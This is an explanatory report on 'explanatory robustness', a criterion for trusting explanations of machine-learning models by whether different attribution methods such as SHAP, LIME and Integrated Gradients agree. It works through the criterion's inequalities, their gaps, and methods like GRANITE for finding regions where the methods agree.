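# Explanatory robustness: testing explanations of a machine-learning model by whether different methods agree

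## Explanation methods and why agreement between them is asked for

Explanatory robustness is a criterion for judging explanations of machine-learning models. An explanation meets it only if different explanation methods with the same goal give the same explanation for the same model, and different explanations for different models. Schuster and Boge, of the Institute for Philosophy and Political Science at TU Dortmund, proposed the criterion in August 2025 in a conceptual paper, *How can we trust opaque systems?* They defined terms, expressed them as inequalities and used them to reinterpret other researchers' studies, but ran no experiments.

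Explanatory robustness is a criterion from explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that develops methods for finding out what a model's output depends on. Researchers have published dozens of these methods. Two methods applied to the same prediction often give different answers, and usually nobody knows which is right.

### A trained model and its parameters

A trained model is a function, written *f*, from inputs to outputs. This report uses two examples, an image classifier and a loan model. The image classifier takes a photograph, stored as a long list of pixel values, and returns a score for each of its labels; the label with the highest score is its prediction. Explaining a prediction requires following only one of these scores, so *f*(*x*) will mean the score for "bird" on photograph *x*. The loan model takes one row of a table (an applicant's age and savings, and the size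 and length of the loan) and returns a score for "good credit risk". *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of this kind, a random forest trained on the German Credit dataset, a public table of loan applicants. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees into one.

Training adjusts the function's parameters, the numbers that determine its output for each input. In a very simple model, the parameters would already be the explanation. If a bank scored applicants as three times savings minus twice the length of the loan, anyone could see what counted and how much. But a deep neural network, the usual kind of image classifier, has millions of parameters (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025, *Unifying VXAI*). Each is typically a weight on a link between two internal units, and none is a weight on a recognizable feature such as "beak" or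 "wing".

Schuster and Boge give two reasons why a neural network is hard to understand. The first is that it has too many parameters for anyone to hold in mind. For the second, they cite earlier work in which Boge argues that the parameters are adjustable quantities that do not represent anything in the world. Someone could therefore trace every multiplication from pixels to score and still not know what the network had detected.

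The loan model is less opaque. Each tree is a chain of readable conditions, such as a loan longer than two years and savings below some sum, but a prediction combines the results of all the trees. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues extract the conditions and count how often each range of values appears. They warn that the count does not reflect how many applicants pass through those conditions, so a range can appear in many conditions but have little effect on predictions.

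An explanation is faithful to the degree that it shows what the model's output depends on. A complete print-out of the parameters would be the most faithful explanation possible, but it would be useless to a reader. Every explanation method therefore leaves out information, and the methods differ in what they leave out.

### Five explanation methods

A local explanation covers one prediction (why did this photograph score high for "bird"?), while a global explanation covers the model as a whole (what does the classifier generally rely on?). The five methods below are local in their basic form. Each returns attribution scores, which are numbers that represent how much each input feature contributed to the output. Scores arranged in the shape of an image form a heatmap. The descriptions follow a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

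A gradient heatmap needs the network and one photograph. For each pixel, it shows the gradient of the "bird" score, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel's value changed very slightly. Many versions show the gradient's size without its sign.

Integrated Gradients needs the network, the photograph and a baseline, a reference input such as an all-black image. The method moves in small steps along a straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the photograph *x*, averages each pixel's gradient over the steps, and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's value in *x* and in *x*′:

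IG*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) · ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*xᵢ* dα

The result is one signed score per pixel, and the scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), the difference between the model's output for the photograph and its output for the baseline.

Grad-CAM requires a convolutional network, a common type of image classifier in which each layer scans the picture with small filters and each filter produces a grid of responses. It takes the grids from the last convolutional layer, weights each by the average gradient of the "bird" score with respect to that grid, adds them up and sets negative values to zero. The result, stretched to the size of the photograph, is a coarse heatmap of the regions that raised the score. Its values do not sum to the score or to any difference between scores.

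LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs one input and the ability to run the model, without access to its internals. It makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The formula's coefficients are the attribution scores. Each score belongs to a column of the table for the loan model, and to a superpixel for the classifier, which is a patch of neighbouring pixels that LIME switches on and off together.

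SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes its scores from game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff among players. Suppose every fact about a loan applicant starts out missing and the facts are supplied one at a time, each changing the model's output by some amount. A feature's score is the average change it produces over all possible orders. A model cannot run on a row with missing values, so the gaps are usually filled with values from a set of reference applicants. Exact calculation is generally infeasible beyond about twenty features. KernelSHAP estimates the scores for any model from a sample of partly filled inputs, and TreeSHAP computes them exactly for forests and other sets of trees. SAGE, a related global method, divides up the model's predictive performance over a whole dataset, giving each feature a single score for the model.

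Not every method works on every model. A random forest's output changes in jumps and is flat in between, so it has no useful gradients. Only LIME, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP therefore work on the loan model, while all the listed methods except TreeSHAP work on the classifier.

Two methods can also disagree when both are working correctly. Sarpong and Commey give a function of a single feature, *f*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−5*x*), with the input at 1 and the baseline at 0. The curve climbs steeply and then levels off. At *x* = 1 its gradient is about 0.034, so a gradient method rates the feature as close to irrelevant. Integrated Gradients gives it 0.993, nearly thirty times as much. The results differ because the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change around the current input, while Integrated Gradients measures the effect of the full change from the baseline to that input.

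### The ground-truth problem

Explanations of real models cannot be checked against known correct answers, as predictions can. Anyone can check the classifier's label by looking at the photograph, and a bank will eventually learn whether the applicant repaid. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) draws this contrast with prediction tasks, and *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for tabular data, makes the same point about real tabular data like the loan model's.

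*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label in the world from those that influence the model's prediction. Suppose that every bird in the training photographs was flying and the classifier learned to respond to blue sky. An explanation that highlighted the sky would be correct about the model, even though sky does not make anything a bird. XAI methods mostly aim to explain the model, including any spurious patterns it has learned, so common sense is a poor way to judge them.

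Dembinsky and colleagues use a photograph of a bird to show why it is hard to judge a heatmap by looking at it. If the heatmap highlights the background, the model may be flawed and the heatmap faithful, or the model may be sound and the heatmap wrong. A heatmap that highlights the bird is also inconclusive, since a flawed model and an unfaithful heatmap can together produce it. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the model reached its output, which is what the heatmap was meant to show.

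One way to test how much a network relies on a bird's wings is to remove them from the photograph and measure how far the score drops. However, whatever fills the gap may be unlike anything in the training data, so part of the drop may come from the filling. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this problem by using artificial data. They build on FunnyBirds, an earlier dataset of computer-drawn birds in which a researcher can remove a part cleanly and take the change in the model's output as that part's true importance. They extend the approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series.

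Artificial data help a good deal, but they do not settle everything. Suppose a model multiplies two features, *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, and both equal 1. Setting either feature to zero takes the output from 1 to 0, so importance by removal is 1 for each, and the two importances add up to twice the output. Shapley values with a baseline of zero give each feature one half. The two methods differ even though the model is fully known, because "contribution" has more than one reasonable definition. Sarpong and Commey go further, arguing that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct is usually ill-posed until someone specifies which mathematical properties an attribution should have.

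### Comparing the methods with one another

When there is no correct answer to check a method's output against, researchers can still compare it with the output of other methods. If several methods with different weaknesses reach the same result, that result is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. Similarly, if a second thermometer of a different make shows the same fever, a fault in the first is no longer a good explanation of the reading.

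For the loan model, LIME might report that the length of the loan did most to lower an applicant's score. That result could depend on which altered copies of the applicant's data LIME happened to draw, and a new draw might put savings first. TreeSHAP calculates its explanation from the model's trees and draws no random copies, so if it also puts the length of the loan first, an unlucky draw no longer explains the result. KernelSHAP would be a less useful check because, like LIME, it runs the model on altered rows, some of which may describe impossible people, such as a nineteen-year-old with twenty years in the same job. An error caused by the model's behaviour on such rows could appear in both outputs. Philosophers of science have long discussed how much agreement can prove when methods share faults of this kind.

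Kathirgamanathan and colleagues already use the idea informally. Their interface shows TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME scores for the same forest side by side, along with the extracted rules, and the user judges by eye whether they match. Schuster and Boge want a definition that specifies a distance between explanations and a tolerance, so that agreement doesn't depend on visual judgment. They also want explanations to differ when the models differ, since methods that return much the same explanation for any model would agree for no good reason. Finally, they want each method to pass a test on its own before it is compared with others.

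They also claim that, unless the ground-truth problem is solved, these kinds of consistency are in general the only available way to make explanations more trustworthy. This seems too strong. Researchers can test a method on artificial data and transfer some of their confidence in it to real models. There are also many technical measures of explanation quality, which Dembinsky and colleagues sort into 41 groups. Still, these alternatives are not strong. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues report that studies of the measures keep finding many of the popular ones unreliable and unstable across experimental settings. Schuster and Boge quote a complaint by Freiesleben and König that developers tend to score rival methods on the very property their own method optimises, which turns benchmarks into "advertisement space".

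### Three meanings of "robustness"

In machine learning, "robustness" most often means something other than agreement between explanation methods, and the literature on explanations uses the word in yet another sense. These senses differ in what changes and what should stay the same.

| Sense | What changes | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness of a model | The input, slightly | The prediction |
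| Robustness of one method's explanations | The input, slightly | The explanation from that method |
| Explanatory robustness (agreement between methods) | The explanation method | The explanation |

A model lacks robustness in the ordinary sense if small alterations to a photograph, sometimes too small for a person to see, change the model's label from "bird" to something else. Researchers call the altered photographs adversarial examples. This lack of robustness is a property of the classifier and doesn't depend on any explanation of it.

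Attributional robustness is the stability of one method's explanations when a small change to the input leaves the predicted label the same. It is lacking if, for example, someone changes a photograph slightly and the classifier still returns "bird", but the heatmap moves from the head to a corner of the sky. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that the usual tests confuse this with the robustness of the model. In one of their examples, they added random noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel value. The noisy copies stayed close to the original, yet the network misclassified about half of them; at 0.06 it misclassified 85 per cent. When the output changes that much, a faithful explanation ought to change as well, so the change should not count against the method. They therefore count two inputs as similar only if the model's score for the predicted class is also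 nearly the same on both.

A test of explanatory robustness keeps the classifier and the photograph unchanged and switches the explanation method, for example from Grad-CAM to Integrated Gradients or from SHAP to LIME. The three properties do not always occur together. Every method may give the same heatmap for a photograph even though a little noise easily fools the classifier. Two methods may also each be steady under noise but disagree, with one always highlighting the head and the other the wings. Schuster and Boge note that some researchers equate robust explanation with the steadiness of a single method. Schuster and Boge call this steadiness explanation method robustness and treat it as one part of the prior test.

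## The requirement stated as inequalities

Schuster and Boge state explanatory robustness in a sentence and then as inequalities. They express the demand for agreement as an upper limit on the distance between two explanations, and the demand for different explanations of different cases as a lower limit.

### The agreement condition

Call the two methods *F* and *F̂*, and the explanations they return *X* and *X̂*. For local explanations, Schuster and Boge write the prediction as an input-output pair, *zᵢ* = ⟨*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*⟩. For the image classifier, *xᵢ* is a photograph and *yᵢ* is the classifier's output for it. The subscript only numbers the cases. The agreement condition (ER-1) for local explanations is

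*d*(*X*(*zᵢ*), φ(*X̂*(*zᵢ*))) < ε

*X*(*zᵢ*) is the first method's explanation of the prediction and *X̂*(*zᵢ*) is the second method's. One may be a heatmap and the other a list of scores, so the comparison transformation φ converts the second into the form of the first. The distance measure *d* then gives a single number, which is zero if the two explanations are identical and must stay below the tolerance ε. The formula therefore replaces "the same explanation" in the sentence with "an explanation closer than ε".

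For global explanations, the model *f* takes the place of the input-output pair:

*d*(*X*(*f*), φ(*X̂*(*f*))) < ε′

The prime marks a separate tolerance, because a distance that is small between two explanations of a whole model may be large between two explanations for one photograph.

### The distinctness condition

The distinctness condition (ER-2) is meant to catch methods that agree regardless of the model, such as two heatmap methods that always highlight the centre of the photograph. Its local and global forms are

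*d*′(*zᵢ*, *zⱼ*) > γ ⇒ *d*(*X*(*zᵢ*), φ(*X̂*(*zⱼ*))) > σ

*D*(*f*, *f*′) > γ′ ⇒ *d*(*X*(*f*), φ(*X̂*(*f*′))) > σ′

The arrow means "if the left side holds, the right side must hold". On the left, *d*′ measures the distance between two predictions, and *D*, the model distance, measures the distance between two models. The thresholds γ and γ′ set how far apart the two predictions or models must be before the condition applies. On the right, the first method's explanation of one case must be more than σ away from the second method's explanation of the other case.

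Schuster and Boge write the two tolerances as ε and ϵ, which are two shapes of the same letter, so this report renames the second one σ. If the tolerances were equal, almost every distance would count as either agreement or difference. Having two different values means that explanations can be too far apart to agree but too close together to count as distinct.

### A worked example

Suppose two banks each have a loan model that uses three features. Global methods A and B return one score per feature, and the scores for each model add up to 1. Both outputs already have the same form, so φ changes nothing.

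| | Length of loan | Savings | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, model 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Method B, model 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Method B, model 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Let *d* be the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The two methods' scores for model 1 differ by 0.1, 0.1 and 0, so the distance between them is √0.02, or about 0.14. With a tolerance ε′ of 0.2, the methods agree on model 1.

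Now suppose the two models differ enough that *D* exceeds γ′. A's scores for model 1 differ from B's scores for model 2 by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.6, a distance of √0.62, or about 0.79. If σ′ is 0.5, this comparison meets the distinctness condition.

If we replace B with a broken method that returns 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for every model, the new method still agrees with A on model 1, at the same distance of 0.14. But its scores for model 2 are also only 0.14 from A's scores for model 1, far short of 0.5, so the pair fails the distinctness condition.

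A researcher could also have caught the broken B by testing the agreement condition on model 2. If A gave model 2 the scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, they would lie about 0.65 from B's unchanging scores, well outside the tolerance. The distinctness condition is essential when both methods are broken. If A also ignored the model and always returned 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the two methods' scores would always be 0.14 apart and would pass every agreement test.

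Passing both conditions also constrains each method individually. Suppose the working versions of A and B agree on model 2 as well. A's scores for model 1 lie more than 0.5 from B's scores for model 2, which lie less than 0.2 from A's scores for model 2. By the triangle inequality, A's scores for the two models must then differ by more than 0.3. The same reasoning applies to B if the methods agree on model 1. So a pair of methods cannot pass both conditions on two distant models if either method gives those models nearly the same explanation. The prior test of each method alone (EMR) checks for this fault directly.

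### The relaxed version

The strict distinctness condition is too strong for some local explanations, as Schuster and Boge acknowledge. A 25-year-old with no savings and a 60-year-old with large savings may both get a low score because they asked for a very long loan. Their cases are far apart, yet the same explanation could be right for both. The relaxed condition (ER-2′) therefore allows some coincidences:

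Pr[*d*(*X*(*zᵢ*), φ(*X̂*(*zⱼ*))) < Δ | *d*′(*zᵢ*, *zⱼ*) > γ] < λ

The vertical bar means "given that". Among pairs of predictions more than γ apart, the probability that the two methods' explanations are closer than Δ must be below λ. With λ at 0.05, fewer than ten of 200 distant pairs of applicants could receive explanations that close. The global version uses models instead of predictions and has its own Δ′ and λ′. Schuster and Boge print the local threshold γ in this version, where their strict global condition has γ′. This is presumably a slip, since γ applies to distances between predictions and γ′ to distances between models.

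The formula also does not specify the population over which the probability is taken. For predictions, a fairly natural choice is to draw pairs of applicants from the bank's records. It is much less clear which population of models to draw from. A collection of near-copies of one network and a collection of unrelated architectures could give quite different probabilities for the same two methods.

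Schuster and Boge would let λ vary as well, so that researchers can mark out regions where distant cases should probably receive the same explanation. That makes sense for the two applicants above. But the requirement remains a test only if researchers fix the regions before they see the explanations. Otherwise, whenever distant cases received the same explanation, researchers could say they had expected it.

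### Thresholds and the limits of a pass

Schuster and Boge call the tolerances "contextually determined" and give no values, so the inequalities cannot be tested until someone chooses them. The distance of 0.14 between A and B passes at a tolerance of 0.2 and fails at 0.1. Extreme tolerances make the conditions trivial. Scores that are never negative and add up to 1 are at most √2 (about 1.41) apart, so every pair of methods would agree at a tolerance of 1.5. If γ′ exceeds the largest distance between any two models under study, the distinctness condition applies to no pair of models and cannot fail.

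The formulas also don't require σ to be at least as large as ε. If ε is 0.5 and σ is 0.2, two explanations 0.3 apart would count as the same when they explain one model and as distinct when they explain two different models. A sensible application would rule this out, but the person applying the formulas has to add that constraint.

Even with good thresholds, an explanation that passes the test is not necessarily trustworthy. Schuster and Boge write that an explanation can be robust "only if" the methods agree and discriminate, which is a necessary condition. They then introduce the inequalities as a formal definition, which would normally give a sufficient condition too. These statements are consistent if the inequalities define explanatory robustness, and robustness is only one of the things a trustworthy explanation needs. That reading matches their description of the criteria as a necessary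 condition for trustworthy AI.

Passing both conditions does not guarantee that the explanations are correct. Suppose a shared programming error made both A and B swap the first and last columns, so that the length of the loan always received the score that belonged to age. Swapping the same two columns in every row leaves every distance unchanged, so the methods would still pass both conditions, even though their explanations would be wrong for both models.

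### The model missing from the local formula

The local conditions specify an input and an output but not the model that connects them, and two models can map the same input to the same output for different reasons. Suppose one model returns the first of two features, *f*₁ = *x*₁, and another returns the second, *f*₂ = *x*₂. If both features equal 1, both models return 1. With a baseline of zero, however, the Shapley values of *x*₁ and *x*₂ are 1 and 0 for the first model and 0 and 1 for the second.

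Trained models can also make the same prediction but get different explanations. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression, which is a simple weighted sum turned into a probability, on each of 24 datasets. He kept the test cases on which all five models predicted the same class, about 68 per cent on average, and ranked the features by SHAP score for each model. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was below 0.5 in 35.4 per cent of 93,510 comparisons between two models. One dataset, COMPAS, covers criminal defendants in the United States. When a tree-based model and the logistic regression both classed defendants as high-risk, the main factor by SHAP score was prior convictions for the tree-based model and age for the logistic regression.

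These figures probably overstate the problem for the local formula. The models agreed on a class label, but their underlying probabilities may have differed, so many of the pairs would not be identical if the output *y* is a probability. Thackshanaramana also computed exact SHAP scores for the trees but estimated them from samples for the logistic regression, which may explain part of the disagreement. The two-feature example has neither weakness and is enough to establish the gap. The study suggests that the gap is likely to matter in practice when researchers record only the predicted label.

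Neural networks show the effect too, even when they share an architecture. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in the random choices made during training. For pairs of similarly accurate networks that predicted the same class for the same input, they measured the share of highest-scoring features that the two had in common. Networks with different random starting weights generally shared fewer of these features than networks that differed only in the order of their training data, though the contrast was weaker for images than for tables. Apicella and colleagues warn that a low overlap does not prove that two networks work by different mechanisms. An earlier conference paper, *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (Brunet, Anderson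 and Zemel, 2022), showed that the choice among nearly equally good models can lead to different explanations.

A simple repair to the agreement condition is to write *X*(*f*, *zᵢ*) for the first method's explanation and *X̂*(*f*, *zᵢ*) for the second's. This makes explicit that both methods must explain the same model, which is surely what Schuster and Boge intend.

The local distinctness condition needs revision. When two models give the same output for the same input, their distance *d*′ is zero, so the condition never applies to them. A pair of faulty methods that used only the input and the output would give *f*₁ and *f*₂ the same explanation, and the condition would not detect the fault. The global condition compares models, but it requires explanations of whole models, which many heatmap methods do not provide. Requiring different models to have different local explanations would be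 too strict, since two classifiers may treat one photograph alike and differ only on others.

### One explanation or all of them

The formulas also don't specify how many cases must pass. Suppose Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients agree on 90 of 100 photographs. If the agreement condition applies to each prediction separately, 90 explanations pass and ten fail. If it must hold for every prediction, the two methods fail as a pair and none of the 100 explanations is robust.

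Other conditions in this literature are explicit about this. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) limits how far one method's explanation may move when the input changes slightly, "for all perturbations" up to a stated size. ER-1 has no such phrase, but the accompanying sentence refers to "an explanation" in the singular, which favours the case-by-case reading. That reading is also more useful to a rejected loan applicant, who mainly wants to know about their own decision.

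However, case-by-case testing can miss a broken method. Method B from the example would agree with A on any model whose scores fell within 0.2 of B's fixed answer, so a researcher who looked only at those models would see nothing wrong. The distinctness condition has to bring in other cases, but the formula does not specify which or how many. Requiring agreement on a stated share of cases would be a compromise. Schuster and Boge mention that the agreement condition could require a high probability of similar explanations for similar models or predictions, but they do not develop the idea.

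The formulas also compare only two methods at a time, and two methods can each agree with another method without agreeing with each other. Suppose a third method, C, gives model 1 the scores 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. C is 0.14 from B, and B is 0.14 from A, but A and C are 0.28 apart. At a tolerance of 0.2, B agrees with both A and C, but A and C disagree and name different features as the most important. *EEG-Xplain* (2026), a framework for explaining models of brain recordings, handles several methods by averaging the rank correlation over all pairs. An average is convenient but can hide an outlier. Correlations of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.5 average 0.65, although one method agrees much less with the other two than they do with each other. Requiring every pair to agree would avoid this, but a single poor method could then make an explanation fail even when all the others support it.

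The inequalities do not restrict which two methods are compared. If *F* and *F̂* are the same method and it involves no random sampling, the distance in the agreement condition is zero, and passing is no evidence of robustness. Schuster and Boge exclude this case in their text by asking for different methods with the same goal, but the inequalities include neither requirement.

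## When two methods have the same goal

Schuster and Boge apply the agreement condition only to methods with the same explanatory goal. They rule out comparing a global SHAP explanation with a local LIME explanation. SHAP scores for the whole loan model might rank loan length first, while LIME might rank savings first for one applicant who has almost none. Both explanations could be correct, so the difference would not count against either.

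Two methods can share a scope and still compute different things. Schuster and Boge's two examples of a goal are explaining the system's overall functioning and explaining an individual decision. By that description, any two local methods, which explain individual decisions, can be compared. But even a single local method, Integrated Gradients, can give different scores for the same prediction, each correct for the baseline used. For the product *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ with both features equal to 1, a baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature one half, as Shapley values do. Sarpong and Commey show that a baseline of (1, 0) gives scores of 0 and 1, because only the second feature changes between that baseline and the input.

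### Filling in absent features

Sarpong and Commey trace differences of this kind to five choices: how a method represents an absent feature, which reference input it uses, which path it follows from the reference to the input, which altered inputs it samples, and how it passes a score back through a network's layers. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods mainly by two choices, how they fill in absent features and how they assign credit for interactions, where one feature's effect depends on the value of another.

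Many methods need the model's output when only some features are known. Write *k* for the values of the known features, *A* for the absent features, which vary across the data, and E for an average. There are three common ways to fill the gap:

Baseline filling: *f*(*k*, *b*)

Marginal filling: E[*f*(*k*, *A*)]

Conditional filling: E[*f*(*k*, *A*) | *K* = *k*]

Suppose the loan model has a 22-year-old applicant's age but not their savings. Baseline filling inserts one fixed sum *b*, such as the average savings in the dataset. Marginal filling inserts the savings of each applicant in the dataset, whatever their age, and averages the outputs. Conditional filling does the same but uses only the savings of other 22-year-olds. This avoids unrealistic applicants, but it requires estimating what is typical for every combination of known features, which is hard when there are many features.

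Fumagalli and colleagues prove that marginal filling equals baseline filling with the average as the baseline if the model is linear, and that conditional filling equals marginal filling if the features are independent. Real features are often correlated, though, and the choice of filling method can then determine whether a feature gets any credit.

Suppose a model's score equals the applicant's savings and ignores age. Both features are measured in standard deviations from the average and follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8. For an applicant who is 1 above average on both, SHAP with marginal filling gives savings 1 and age 0, while SHAP with conditional filling gives savings 0.6 and age 0.4. With conditional filling, learning the applicant's age before their savings raises the expected score by 0.8, because older applicants tend to have more savings, and learning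 it afterwards adds nothing. SHAP averages these two changes to give age 0.4.

Marginal filling is better for finding out which features the model uses, and conditional filling for finding out which features carry information about the prediction. Schuster and Boge accept both the model and structures in the data as proper objects of explanation, so by their standard these are two different goals, even though both explanations concern the same applicant. A method's name alone doesn't identify its goal. TreeSHAP, for example, has one version that uses marginal filling and another that approximates conditional filling from how the training data passed through the trees. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions give different scores whenever features are correlated.

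### The neighbourhood that counts as local

LIME also requires someone to choose how far its altered copies of the input may differ from the original. For the earlier curve *f*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−5*x*), a straight line fitted to points very close to *x* = 1 is nearly flat, like the gradient there, while a least-squares line fitted to points spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a slope of about 0.73. Both lines describe the model's behaviour "around" the input, but a reader would draw opposite conclusions from them about whether the feature matters.

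A neighbourhood can also be defined without using distance. MAPLE, a relative of LIME, gives more weight to training examples that a set of decision trees groups with the input. Sarpong and Commey conclude that locality is a modelling assumption about which altered inputs should represent nearby cases. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju had already proposed in 2022 that attribution methods are local approximations of one function, the model. On this view, two methods can both approximate the model well and still disagree, because they approximate it over different regions.

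### Three ways to credit an interaction

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, build on the scheme of Fumagalli and colleagues and illustrate it with a small artificial model:

*f* = 3*X*₁*X*₂ + *X*₃ + 2*X*₄

*X*₁ follows a normal distribution around 0. *X*₂ and *X*₃ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. *X*₄ follows a normal distribution centred on the value of *X*₃, so those two features are correlated. When all four features equal 1, the model's output is 6, compared with an average of 0 over the data.

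How much of the 6 is due to *X*₁? With marginal filling throughout, there are three defensible answers.

One approach starts with every feature absent and adds *X*₁ alone. The interaction term becomes 3*X*₂, which averages 0 because *X*₂ is as often −1 as 1, so the output does not change and *X*₁ gets 0. This approach ignores interactions. Partial dependence plots, which show the model's average output as one feature varies, use it.

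Another approach, used by PredDiff, starts with the complete input and measures how the prediction changes when one feature is missing. Without *X*₁, the interaction term averages 0 instead of 3, so the output falls from 6 to 3 and *X*₁ gets 3, the full value of the interaction.

SHAP averages each feature's contribution over all orders of adding the features. In half of them *X*₁ comes before *X*₂ and adds 0, and in the other half it comes after *X*₂ and adds 3. *X*₁ therefore gets 1.5, and the two features share the interaction equally.

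| Treatment of interactions | *X*₁ | *X*₂ | *X*₃ | *X*₄ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Shared | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Counted in full | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 |

Only the scores that split the interaction between *X*₁ and *X*₂ add up to the model's output. Counting interactions in full credits the same 3 points to both features, while ignoring interactions credits them to neither. Herbinger and colleagues prove that, in general, if two methods fill in absent features in the same way and differ only in how they credit interactions, the gap between their scores is a weighted sum of the model's interactions.

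The three approaches agree if the researcher uses only data in which *X*₂ = 1. The model then reduces to 3*X*₁ + *X*₃ + 2*X*₄, so adding *X*₁ raises the output by 3 regardless of which other features are already present. All three approaches therefore give *X*₁ a score of 3.

A similar restriction removes conflicts between marginal and conditional filling. If interactions are ignored, *X*₄ gets 2 with marginal filling but about 2.76 with conditional filling, because an *X*₄ of 1 makes it likely that *X*₃ is 1 too. Among data with *X*₃ = 1, *X*₄ carries no further information about *X*₃, so the two fillings agree. However, both now give *X*₄ a score of 0, because the average *X*₄ in that region is 1 and an *X*₄ of 1 no longer raises the output above the average. The earlier scores of 2 and 2.76 measured something different, because they were based on a comparison with all the data rather than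 only the data with *X*₃ = 1.

### Searching for regions of agreement

GRANITE is also the name of an algorithm that looks for such regions. It works in four steps:

1. The researcher picks two kinds of explanation that differ in one choice, such as ignoring interactions or counting them in full.
2. For each feature, the algorithm runs the model on every combination of one row's value for that feature with another row's values for the rest. With 1,000 rows and ten features, that makes ten million runs.
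3. The algorithm tries up to 40 ways of splitting the data on each feature. For each split, it recalculates both explanations on each side, using only the rows on that side to fill in absent features, and adds up the disagreement that remains. It keeps the best split and repeats the search within each part.
4. It stops at a chosen depth, or earlier if a region has too few rows or little disagreement left. It then undoes any split that reduced the disagreement too little to justify an extra region.

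For local explanations, we can measure how much two methods disagree in a region by squaring the difference between their scores for each feature, summing over the features, and averaging over the rows.

Herbinger and colleagues tested the algorithm on about 17,000 hourly records of bicycle rentals. They found the regions on training data and measured the disagreement on separate test data. For a gradient-boosted model, which adds up many small decision trees, these shares of the original disagreement remained:

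| Explanations compared | One level of splits | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local effects, interactions in full or ignored | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Global importance, interactions in full or ignored | 42% | 16% | 6% |
| Local effects, conditional or marginal filling | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| Global importance, conditional or marginal filling | 26% | 6% | 3% |

Three levels of splits produce at most eight regions. A neural network and a random forest gave similar results, with 2 to 16 per cent of the disagreement left at that depth. Some decrease was expected because the algorithm chooses its splits to reduce disagreement. The more interesting result is that so few regions were enough. Some regions were also easy to interpret. On working days the model's predictions peaked at rush hour, and on other days in the afternoon.

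Herbinger and colleagues calculated both explanations from the same model runs, so the experiment does not show that separately written software would agree in the same regions. They define disagreement as a difference that comes from the choice of filling or interaction credit, which excludes differences caused by a programming error in one tool.

Two methods can agree that a feature has no importance even when the model depends on it, as happened with "working day" in the bicycle data. This column is redundant, because its value follows from the day of the week and the holiday column. Permutation importance, which shuffles a column and measures how much worse the model predicts, ranked "working day" second among the ten features because the model relies on it. Conditional importance, which shuffles values only among rows that are similar in their other features, gave it no importance. Within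 GRANITE's regions both methods gave it no importance, but largely because the algorithm had used "working day" to draw the regions. The feature still matters globally, as Herbinger and colleagues point out, but a reader who saw only the regional scores would miss this.

The approach also works less well when effects change gradually, because it then needs many regions. For simulated data on a robot arm with eight joint angles, GRANITE produced eight regions, which meant 64 curves to read. Herbinger and colleagues reduced the number of regions to four by leaving interactions between pairs of features in the explanation and removing only those among three or more. They have applied the method only to tables so far, so its value for the image classifier is unknown.

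### A protocol for disagreements

Besides splitting the data, researchers can respond to a disagreement by looking for its source, and Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol for this. The researcher first checks that both methods explain the same output and use the same features. One method might explain a probability and the other a raw score, or one might score pixels and the other superpixels. The researcher then checks that both methods fill in absent features the same way and use the same baselines. Next, the researcher estimates each method's sampling error by comparing its scores with those from a much longer run. The researcher should report a substantive disagreement only if the methods match on all these points.

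Suppose KernelSHAP ranks savings first for an applicant and TreeSHAP ranks the length of the loan first. Both explain the same probability and use the same columns, but KernelSHAP used marginal filling and TreeSHAP did not. The researcher switches TreeSHAP to marginal filling with the same reference applicants. If the order still differs, the researcher increases KernelSHAP's sample size. If a large gap remains, one of the two programs probably contains an error.

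The protocol doesn't check how methods credit interactions. A partial dependence plot and PredDiff can explain the same output of the toy model, with the same features, the same marginal filling and no sampling error. They would pass every check and still give *X*₁ scores of 0 and 3, so the protocol would class the disagreement as substantive even though neither method has made a mistake. Sarpong and Commey come closer to covering this in their longer reporting checklist, where they ask researchers to state how a method samples combinations of features. The protocol needs a similar check for how methods credit interactions.

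They also go too far in claiming that two methods' disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function (their term for the filling rule), baseline, path and perturbation distribution. A researcher who deliberately changes one of these choices can learn a good deal from the result. In the savings example, switching from marginal to conditional filling moved 0.4 of the credit to age. Since the model ignored age, that change came from the correlation in the data. If the features had been independent, the switch would have made no difference. A researcher learns little from a disagreement between methods that differ in several unrecorded ways at once.

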